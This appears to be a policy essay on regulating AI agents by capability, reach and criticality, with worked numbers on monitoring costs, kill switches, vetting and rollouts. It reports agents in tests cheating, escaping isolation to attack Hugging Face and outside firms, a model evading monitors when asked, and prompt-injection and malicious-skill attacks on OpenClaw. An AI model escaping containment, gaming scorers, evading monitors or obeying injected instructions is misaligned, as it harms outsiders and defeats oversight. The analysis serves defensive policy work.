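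OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, and the April 2025 version seems to be the latest available. On 29 September, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns through trial and reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that these guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, and that OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

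The November account fills part of that gap, but it mainly describes what OpenAI does now. A trigger also needs to specify what the company must do when a model or its access changes. Otherwise OpenAI could alter its practice without breaking any published rule.

### How reach changes a monitor

The same monitor can be practical for one agent and unworkable for another. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and a person takes ten minutes to check each alarm. Agent A's 400 users average five sessions a day, which would produce about two false alarms and 20 minutes of checking daily. Agent B's 50 million users average two sessions a day, which would produce about 100,000 false alarms and 17,000 hours of checking daily.

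| Agent | Sessions a day | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2 | 1, for 20 minutes |
| B | 100 million | 100,000 | About 2,080 |

B's reviewers would also spend almost all their time on false alarms. If 100 of B's daily sessions were harmful and the monitor caught 90 of them, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. People who check a thousand false alarms in a row are quite likely to miss the next real one.

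One solution is to put more automated checks between the monitor and the reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for its own models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that small detectors first look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and that OpenAI accepts some false alarms at this stage to miss fewer problems. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If that model also flags a concern, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened.

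If later checks cleared 99% of B's false alarms, 1,000 a day would remain, enough work for about 21 people. But each check can also clear a real problem by mistake. Two checks in sequence that each catch 90% of harmful sessions together catch only 81%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

OpenAI partly guards against this by sending the second check a random 5% of the activity that passes the first. Its frontier training runs and internal coding work go straight to the second check. For B, a 5% sample would mean almost 5 million extra reviews a day, so its developer would probably choose a much smaller sample.

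B's developer could also let users handle most alarms. When the monitor flags a purchase, B could wait and ask the customer to confirm it. A false alarm then delays one customer by a few seconds. This wouldn't work for A, because the main worry is a malicious user, who would confirm the attack.

A's developer can use a far more sensitive monitor. Even if it wrongly flagged 5% of sessions, there would be only 100 false alarms a day, which two people could just about check. Each flagged session could stop until someone had looked at it. A therefore needs a monitor that rarely misses an attack, even if it raises false alarms at a rate that would be unworkable for B.

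D's developer should estimate review work from its agent's activity, because an estimate based on its reach rating would be far too low. D rates 1 for reach, like A, but its 1,000 copies could make over a million decisions a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of those decisions would produce at least 1,000 false alarms a day, enough work for about 21 reviewers.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to updating its weights. If the monitored inference costs $100 million, monitoring adds about $20 million. If that inference is 30% of a company's total computing, monitoring adds about 6% to the total. Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high unless a company monitors everything it runs.

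When OpenAI published the estimate in August, its new system covered two kinds of work:

- all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol
- since 7 August, any other use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI warned that the cost of monitoring varied substantially between training and evaluation work. By November it was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that used tools. The 20% estimate predates that expansion, so it may not reflect the cost of monitoring a public product.

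The estimate also leaves out reviewers' time, which could cost more than the computing. If each of B's sessions used one cent of computing, monitoring at 20% would cost $200,000 a day, while paying 2,080 reviewers $200 a day each would cost about $416,000. For a product like B, improving the monitor's accuracy could save more than making it cheaper to run.

Early evidence for such monitoring is encouraging. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors in place. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it expanded the system, so catching it is weaker evidence than catching a new one would be.

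The monitors did catch a new breach on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alarm three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. A single live case can't show how many problems the monitors miss.

### Stopping an agent

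An alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job has its own identity number. Whenever a job requests model output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. A stop order withdraws that permission, so it works even if the job's code is faulty. If the central system breaks down, no research job gets any output.

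This design suits Agent D very well because a mistaken stop only delays some research, which matters much less than containing a very capable agent. However, CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how many false alarms led to interventions.

B needs a different response to a faulty update. Turning B off would leave 50 million people without their email assistant, so its developer should normally restore the previous version. The developer would also need a list of the purchases the faulty version made and the messages it sent, to cancel orders and warn the people affected.

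For Agent C, 35 seconds could be far too long, because a fault in an electricity network can spread within seconds. Stopping C's output also wouldn't reverse a setting it had already changed. The equipment should therefore have physical limits that C can't override, such as a maximum voltage. Turning C off automatically whenever its monitor failed could cause trouble if engineers had come to depend on C. They need to be able to run the equipment without it, and to practise often enough to do so in an emergency.

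## Testing the design on a very capable agent with few users

Agent A finds software flaws for 400 users at 40 vetted organisations, and the combining rule puts it in Tier 4 because of its capability alone. Its developer, which knows every customer and can cut any of them off, might reasonably object to meeting the same requirements as a company that sells an equally capable agent to anyone.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both faced a version of this choice with models that were very good at breaking into computers. Each gave a small group of customers abilities that it kept from the public.

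### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public got no access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the participants included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, and it offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

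Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

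A small user count can therefore be misleading. Anthropic picked these partners because many other people depend on their software, so a programme like Glasswing will tend to combine low reach with high criticality. Agent A has the same pattern, scoring 1 for reach and 3 for criticality.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

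Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of biology researchers, but leave the cyber ones on. This is more sensible than relaxing all the safeguards for every trusted customer, because a laboratory that designs medicines doesn't need a tool that breaks into computers.

Anthropic kept some protections for everyone, including vetted customers. It stores all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it can look for attacks that spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an exception for some vetted security customers who already had an arrangement under which Anthropic stored none of their data. They can keep that arrangement until Anthropic finishes a system that does the monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic has less oversight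 of these customers, who have the more dangerous version.

The timing of the June release is also a little awkward. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it judged Fable's safeguards good enough. It may have finished the work in between, but outsiders had no easy way to tell.

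Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for all its customers. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so foreign users got no exemption for being known and trusted. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

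### Astra's release terms

OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity when it released the model on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in 12, but OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and looks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

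A small group of "alpha testers" got the advanced cyber abilities first. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company wanted defenders to find and fix flaws without the public safeguards hindering them.

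OpenAI treats a misaligned model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company therefore monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in an external deployment, which should include its use by alpha testers. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may get to review the action, but a task run through the API stops.

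Both companies therefore relaxed protections against misuse for customers they had vetted, but mostly kept the protections that let them see what the model was doing.

### Harm from agents with no customers

The incident at Hugging Face shows how much damage a model can do before anyone outside its developer has used it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI test used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

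The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the events did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, so a trigger based on OpenAI's customers would have missed the danger.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other warning signs.

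The incident prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to PBS, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and they used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone undiscovered for about three months. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

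Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI has said other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security-testing company Irregular, were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The problem is therefore wider than one badly built test at OpenAI.

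### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

These incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI reduced its models' refusals and ran the test without its usual classifiers to measure the models' full cyber ability (OpenAI, 2026). The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that the company never planned to release. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

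Anthropic's models had their normal safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring the company uses for public releases. Their task was to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. They may have mistaken real computers for part of the exercise, which would be serious but different from knowingly attacking a stranger.

OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would try to compromise the surrounding infrastructure. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT users get. But even a low rate can matter when an agent does a lot of work. In another test that simulated the July conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time. If that rate fell a hundredfold, to 0.56%, 10,000 equally tempting tasks would still produce about 56 attempts.

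Most ordinary tasks are much less tempting. Nobody asks Agent B, which handles email and shopping, to break into software that may have no known flaw. Agent A does this sort of work every day, and its developer would switch off some of its refusals for vetted customers, as the testers did. The incidents are therefore more relevant to a narrow release of a cyber agent than to the public version of the same model.

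Newer models may behave better. Astra made no attempts in OpenAI's simulation of the July conditions and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. But OpenAI designed the July simulation around an incident it already understood, and a model that behaves well in those conditions may still misbehave in others.

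The incidents show that some agents can escape a test environment their developer thought was secure, and that they can harm outsiders even when no customer or malicious user is involved.

### What vetting can and cannot do

Vetting customers reduces the chance that one of them will misuse an agent, but it has almost no effect on what happens if someone steals the model or the agent itself does something harmful.

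Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 people would use Agent A for a serious attack if they could. A release to 10 million people would reach about 100 attackers. A group of 400 would have only a 0.4% chance of including even one, before any vetting. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the model's weights, and a 1% chance that A damages an outsider during testing. Those chances would be about the same with 400 users as with 10 million. If every incident were equally serious, theft and testing accidents would make up nearly 90% of the risk remaining with 400 users.

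Having fewer users may also reduce these dangers a little, because fewer servers may hold the model and fewer copies may run. But a developer can run thousands of copies for its own tests without adding any users, and about 700 agents were enough to break into Hugging Face.

Vetting can also fail. A handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) says one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from information hackers had obtained from another company. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating.

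That group had stolen access, which a developer can withdraw once it notices. Stolen weights are much worse, because the developer can't control a copy on someone else's computer. Toh and Jain note that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit how fast people use it, cut them off, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Under their rule, a modest description can't lower a system's tier, and a short customer list shouldn't lower it either.

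### What the floor should contain

A capability floor can still leave room for a discount, provided the discount applies only to safeguards that vetting can partly replace.

| Safeguard | Main danger | What changes with few, vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with attacks | Malicious users | The developer can relax it for the work each customer needs |
| Checking use across many requests | Malicious users and stolen accounts | The check stays, but people can review more of the alarms themselves |
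| Protecting the weights | Theft | Nothing |
| Isolating the agent during tests and research | An agent that reaches outsiders' systems | Nothing |
| Monitoring what the agent does, with the power to stop it | A misaligned agent | Nothing |

The floor needs both isolation and monitoring because either can fail. In July, the agents got through the isolation in OpenAI's test environment. Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. OpenAI has not reported Astra evading monitors without being asked, but the finding is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

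### Objections to a floor

One objection is that developers use narrow releases to learn how to make wider ones safe. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group in April and had released a similar model to the public by June. If the floor made narrow releases too expensive, a developer might go straight to a wide release or keep the model inside the company, where the risks of theft and escape remain.

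The floor in the table would have allowed Project Glasswing. It should also let a developer turn refusals off for capability tests, as long as isolation and monitoring stay on. OpenAI did not meet this condition in July, because it wasn't monitoring the tests that went wrong.

Another objection is that every delay is dangerous because defenders need a head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. At that rate, delaying access by a month would leave about 5,000 flaws undiscovered for a month longer.

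A delay would probably do less harm than this. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so finding 5,000 more in June might not have led to fixes that month. Most of the protections in the floor are also for the developer's own systems, and the developer can build them while it trains the model. Relaxing refusals for vetted defenders gives them most of what they need.

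A restricted model's lead also doesn't last long. On one of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, from the class of models below Mythos, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. A floor on safeguards based on capability would apply to both models, but rules written for one restricted product might not cover the cheaper model that overtook it.

Some defenders may not need direct access. In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan customers' own code for flaws and suggest fixes, which a person has to approve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky, because the customer receives a fix and can't ask the model to write an attack. That seems right for misuse, although a list of unfixed flaws would still be valuable to a thief. Limiting access in this way doesn't change how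 secure the model's weights are.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 member organisations. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so on those figures at most 0.1% of them had access. The others had to use weaker tools, and even the members lost Mythos 5 at a few hours' notice when the US government intervened.

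Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, responded to the July incident by calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. His company had used its own open-source models to contain and investigate the attack. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan also calls for wider access to defensive tools, but only for "trusted actors", which leaves open who decides which actors are trusted.

This is mainly an objection to vetting, and a floor could make vetting less important. A developer with strong monitoring and well-protected weights can admit more customers because it depends less on choosing each one perfectly. Published admission criteria and a way to appeal would also help. However, the floor concentrates power in another way. It would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model rated 4, and the cost of isolation and monitoring favours large companies. Defenders who want to run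 a model on their own machines would lose out. That loss seems worth accepting for models that can break into well-protected systems unaided, but would be hard to justify for many models below that level.

### Applying the floor to Agents A and D

Agent A should refuse fewer requests than an agent open to the public, because its users are vetted. They could ask it, for example, to write a working attack on an isolated copy of some software. It would still refuse to attack live systems, because no customer needs that to find flaws. Its developer would keep every other safeguard in the table, and the vetting would have to cover contractors as well as the 40 organisations' own staff.

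The developer could also reduce the number of people who need vetting. If 30 of the 40 organisations only want to know what to fix, the developer could send them suggested fixes and give only the other 10 direct access to A. If the users are spread evenly across the organisations, the number of people who could give A instructions would fall from 400 to about 100.

If the developer later offered A to the public, its tier would stay at 4, so the tier alone wouldn't require any change. The discount should therefore depend on vetting. Anyone outside the vetted group should get a version with full refusals, much as Fable's users do.

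Agent D runs research code inside the company that developed it, so it has no customers to vet. The company can vet its employees, but that doesn't reduce the danger from D itself. D runs as 1,000 copies, about as many as there were agents in OpenAI's July test. Those agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to cooperate, so D's monitors need to look for contact between copies as well as bad behaviour by any one copy.

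Better evidence might lower D's capability rating from 4 to 3. Under the earlier table of safeguards, D would then no longer require isolation and full monitoring during development. The July incident suggests that dropping these safeguards would be a mistake. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that did take part would therefore probably have been rated 3, and a requirement that starts at 4 would not have applied to them.

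The design should therefore change to require isolation and full monitoring starting at a rating of 3 whenever a developer turns off an agent's refusals or asks it to break into software. The original requirements can stay for agents rated 3 that do ordinary work.

D's developer also needs a rule for acting on warnings, since OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The same rule would suit D, because stopping all 1,000 copies by mistake might delay research by a few hours, and no customer would notice.

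## Testing the design on a weaker agent with millions of users

Agent B handles email and small purchases for 50 million people. It rates 2 for capability and 1 for criticality, so only its reach puts it in Tier 3. Its developer could fairly ask why an assistant that can't break into anything or spend more than $50 at a time needs more than ordinary product testing.

A widely used agent can do harm without much skill. Small errors add up over millions of sessions. Every copy may share the same flaw, and an instruction that lets an attacker steer one copy will probably work on the rest. People also tend to give an agent more permissions and depend on it more over time.

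### Separate errors and shared flaws

B's users start about 100 million sessions a day. Most of B's mistakes are only a nuisance, but suppose one session in a million goes seriously wrong, for example because B forwards a medical letter to someone's employer. That would harm about 100 people a day, and the daily number would nearly always be between 70 and 130.

Now suppose that B makes no such errors but every copy has the same hidden flaw. Each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something triggers the flaw and harms 2% of users, or a million people. The expected number of people harmed is still 100 a day.

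| | Separate errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people harmed a day | 100 | 100 |
| Most likely number harmed in a year | About 36,500 | None |
| Chance of harming a million people in one day | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of such a day within ten years | Practically zero | About 31% |

A support team that can help 100 people a day could keep up with the separate errors indefinitely, but it would need more than 27 years to help everyone affected by the shared failure.

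The two problems also need different safeguards. B's developer could reduce separate errors by improving the model, or by having B ask before it sends an attachment to someone new. Halving the error rate would spare 50 people a day, but it might not fix a shared flaw in the software around the model. For that, the developer needs gradual rollout and a quick way to restore the previous version. If an update introduced the flaw and only 1% of users had the update when something triggered it, B would harm 10,000 people instead of a million. Gradual rollout would do very little to reduce separate errors that every version makes.

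Complaints would reveal the separate errors within days, but the shared flaw would probably stay hidden for years.

Reid and colleagues point out that a human workforce has no real equivalent of this problem, because employees think independently, while copies of an agent can all repeat one flaw. They add that a failure can spread between agents faster than a person can step in. B's developer should therefore let software start rolling back to the previous version without waiting for a manager's approval.

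### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is a real personal assistant that spread very quickly in early 2026. Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, use a browser and run commands. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, says Steinberger built it in a few weeks with AI-written code and without much testing.

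OpenClaw isn't always a weak agent, since it uses Anthropic's Claude Opus by default, although users can connect other models, including ones that run on their own machines. But many of its problems came from its permissions and how people set it up, so a weaker model would have had them too. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy copy of OpenClaw. Some attackers tried to trick the AI, but the more sophisticated ones ignored it and attacked the software around it.

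Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that by 31 January 2026, the number of copies visible on the public internet had risen from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week. Later counts were higher but measured different things. Cruz found more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February, including copies that were online for only a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* cites a count of 40,214 by SecurityScorecard, a security company. SecurityScorecard had first found 24,034 by searching for page titles. It then searched for the page's icon as well, so some of the increase may reflect a better search. Claw Times, in a repost of a VentureBeat article, reports a later check that found almost 500,000, up from 230,000 a week before. That figure needs more caution, although *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats it.

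Most of the visible copies Censys found still asked for a password-like token, so they weren't necessarily open to attackers. However, Cruz found that OpenClaw would accept a single letter as the token.

The most serious early flaw let an attacker take control of the agent if a user clicked a malicious link, even if the agent accepted connections only from the user's own computer. It affected every version released before a fix on 29 January. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that most of the copies SecurityScorecard found were running older versions, and that attackers could have taken over the host computer in 12,812 cases.

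Confirmed harm from this flaw was much smaller than the exposure. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* said there was no confirmed widespread exploitation. SecurityScorecard linked 549 visible copies to earlier breaches, but that doesn't prove OpenClaw caused the breaches.

The number of security reports can also exaggerate the danger. OpenClaw says it closed 95 of 109 reports labelled "critical" as invalid, some of which complained only that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose. But *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 180 reports that described concrete security concerns and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types. It concludes that these were not isolated bugs, because OpenClaw repeatedly trusted things it should have checked. Both accounts can be right. The security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws, none critical,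 and the project has fixed everything that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own post.

Agent B's developer can repair every copy within hours, whereas each OpenClaw owner had to install the update. A central service makes a faulty update easier to distribute, but also much easier to undo.

### Instructions that reach every copy

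An attacker doesn't always need a flaw in the code. A language model receives both its user's request and the emails or web pages it is working on as text, so it can mistake part of an email for an instruction. Security researchers call this "prompt injection". An attacker could send the same email to millions of B's users, and wording that works on one copy of B has a good chance of working on the others.

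OpenClaw's standard defences seem weak. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a test with 47 attack scenarios in which these defences stopped only 17% of attacks on average. Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, was among the hardest attacks to stop. The testers designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the result doesn't mean that 83% of malicious emails would succeed.

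Attackers can also reach OpenClaw users through add-ons called "skills", which users install from a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious Clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* reports that researchers checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to come from one campaign. Many included instructions for the user to install an extra program that stole passwords. By 16 February, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and the researchers had found 824 malicious ones. That was more than double the earlier number, although the share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

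ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically, but some still got through. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five between February and May 2026. One posed as a financial adviser. Whenever a user asked about money, it made the agent first download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. By editing that list, the publisher could change the advice given by every agent with the skill, with no action from users.

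Another skill instructed agents to pool their owners' cryptocurrency in one wallet. The organiser could then buy a new token at the lowest price, before the agents did. If outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand and bought the token too, the organiser could sell at a profit. A monitor that checked each agent separately might detect only an ordinary payment.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts involved. Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against such attacks, but they published technical details that other researchers can check. Unit 42 reports how the schemes worked but not how many people lost money.

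These schemes reveal a gap in B's safeguards. B rates 2 for authority because it can spend at most $50 on a purchase. But an attacker who made all 50 million copies each buy a worthless $50 item could cost users $2.5 billion.

Agents that rate 4 for reach should therefore also have a limit on what all their copies do together. If B normally makes about 1.7 million purchases a day, software could pause all buying at 5 million, which would cap the loss at $250 million. A second limit could apply to surges in orders from any one seller. It would sometimes delay orders for a product that had become popular for good reasons, but that seems a minor drawback.

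Even a $2.5 billion loss is well below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI counts as severe harm. That supports capping reach at 3 when setting B's tier. The cap would be much harder to defend if B could read password-reset emails.

### Permissions and dependence

Someone might install an assistant to manage a calendar, then connect it to a mailbox, a work account and the locks at home. Each step seems small, but Cruz points out that anyone who takes over the agent gets access to every connected service. Reid and colleagues note that consumers can approve their own use of agents like OpenClaw, whereas a company would normally put a new tool through risk and compliance checks.

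Employees can skip those checks too. According to Securonix's *OpenClaw threat intelligence report*, Token Security found employees running OpenClaw without IT approval at 22% of its business customers, and Noma Security found unapproved copies with privileged access at 53% of its own. Neither group of customers is a random sample, and both security companies benefit from worrying figures. Still, even the lower figure suggests that an employer's official list may leave out many of the agents in use.

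Permissions can also be hard to revoke. The Trail of Bits audit found that an agent working on a long task may keep using access its owner has withdrawn unless it repeatedly checks its permissions.

Suppose B's developer offers an optional connection to users' bank accounts, without B's usual spending limit, and 2% accept. B is unchanged for most users, but a million people now have an agent that can move much larger sums. B should rate 3 for authority, because the rating depends on the most consequential action B is allowed to take. Its tier would stay at 3, but the developer would have to add short-lived credentials and make actions reversible where possible. The developer could also cancel any permission that a user hadn't needed for 90 days.

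Users can come to depend more on B even if the agent itself doesn't change. If B goes down for a day when it is new, people read their own email. A few years later, B may be the only thing keeping track of some users' bills and medical appointments. If a day's outage then made 1% of users miss something important, it would affect 500,000 people, and B's criticality might rise from 1 to 2.

Switching B off also becomes more harmful, and the developer may have to do it if restoring an earlier version doesn't work. Anthropic's customers experienced a sudden withdrawal in June 2026. B's developer could prepare by keeping a simple list of each user's upcoming bills and appointments that stays available when the agent is off.

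### Lighter duties for modest agents

Critics of a reach trigger could argue that it would distract experts from much worse dangers. Few people have the expertise to judge whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, and those who do shouldn't spend their time on email assistants. Suppose 10 agents rate 4 for capability and each needs 20 weeks of expert review. If another 200 agents were in Tier 3 only because of their reach, and each needed four weeks, reviewing those 200 would take up 80% of the experts' time.

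A reach trigger would also impose costs on products that do little harm. A small company's free app might have several million users but earn hardly any revenue. Röttger and colleagues raised a similar concern about burdening more companies.

The best reply is that reach can trigger lighter duties, which people who aren't experts on catastrophic risk can check. For example, someone with ordinary software experience can find out whether B's developer can restore the previous version within an hour. If each check took two days, checking 200 agents would take these reviewers 400 working days.

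Reid and colleagues support the general idea of matching controls to the stakes. They suggest that an organisation might accept more failures and use fewer controls where the possible harm is minor, so the same kind of failure can justify different controls in different deployments. But their advice is for organisations choosing their own controls, and a legal trigger would leave less room for judgement.

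The design needs a small change to follow this principle. It currently requires every Tier 3 developer to send its test results to an outside reviewer. For an agent that is in Tier 3 only because of its reach, that reviewer should be a product-safety specialist, who would look at rollout, incident reports and limits on what all copies of the agent can do together.

Meta's Muse is a real assistant that helps show where such duties might begin. ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that Meta launched Muse on 8 September and that it attracted over 500,000 users and handled two million prompts in its first week. People use it for tasks such as planning trips and tracking expenses. With that many users, it would rate 2 for reach. If one prompt in a million led to a serious error, Muse would have caused about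 two serious errors that week, compared with about 700 for B. Special duties would be hard to justify at two a week, though Muse's early growth suggests that it could reach a rating of 3 quite soon.

Lighter duties don't fully answer the objection, because lawmakers also have limited time. A bill that covered popular assistants as well as dangerous models would probably attract more opposition and take longer to pass. If a government could adopt only one trigger, it should choose capability, because an attacker with A might kill people, while the worst plausible harm from B is lost money and privacy.

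### When the model changes overnight

B counts as a modest agent only while its underlying model is weak. Its developer could replace the model overnight, giving 50 million people a much more capable agent in the same app. If the new model rated 4, B would move to Tier 4 even if its number of users stayed the same.

Gradual rollout is B's main protection against faulty updates, but it wouldn't do much against people who want to misuse a very capable agent. If 1 in 100,000 people would use such an agent for a serious attack, B's users would include about 500 of them. Releasing the new model to 1% of users first would still give it to about five. A faulty update harms people in proportion to how many have it, but one attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

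The developer therefore has to rate the new model and put the capability safeguards in place before giving anyone outside access. Full refusals would be especially important, because nobody can vet 50 million users as carefully as A's 400.

OpenClaw's capability can change without any action by its developer, because users choose which company's model to connect and can switch to a stronger one in the settings. Its capability rating should therefore reflect the strongest model that users can readily connect, even if most choose a cheaper one.

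### Agents that nobody can count

The design relies on someone being able to count an agent's users and change what the agent does. B's developer can do both, but nobody can do either for all of OpenClaw. Anyone can copy and run the code, and Claw Times reports that it has no central off switch and no way to update every copy at once.

Internet scans find only the copies that people have left visible. Many owners reportedly connect through a service that hides their copy from scans, and Censys said there was no authoritative figure for how many do. Counting downloads wouldn't help much, because people can install one download on several machines or never use it.

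If OpenClaw runs on a model hosted by a company such as Anthropic, that company can still limit requests or cut off an account. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, removes this control, so nobody can slow its copies down or restore an earlier version.

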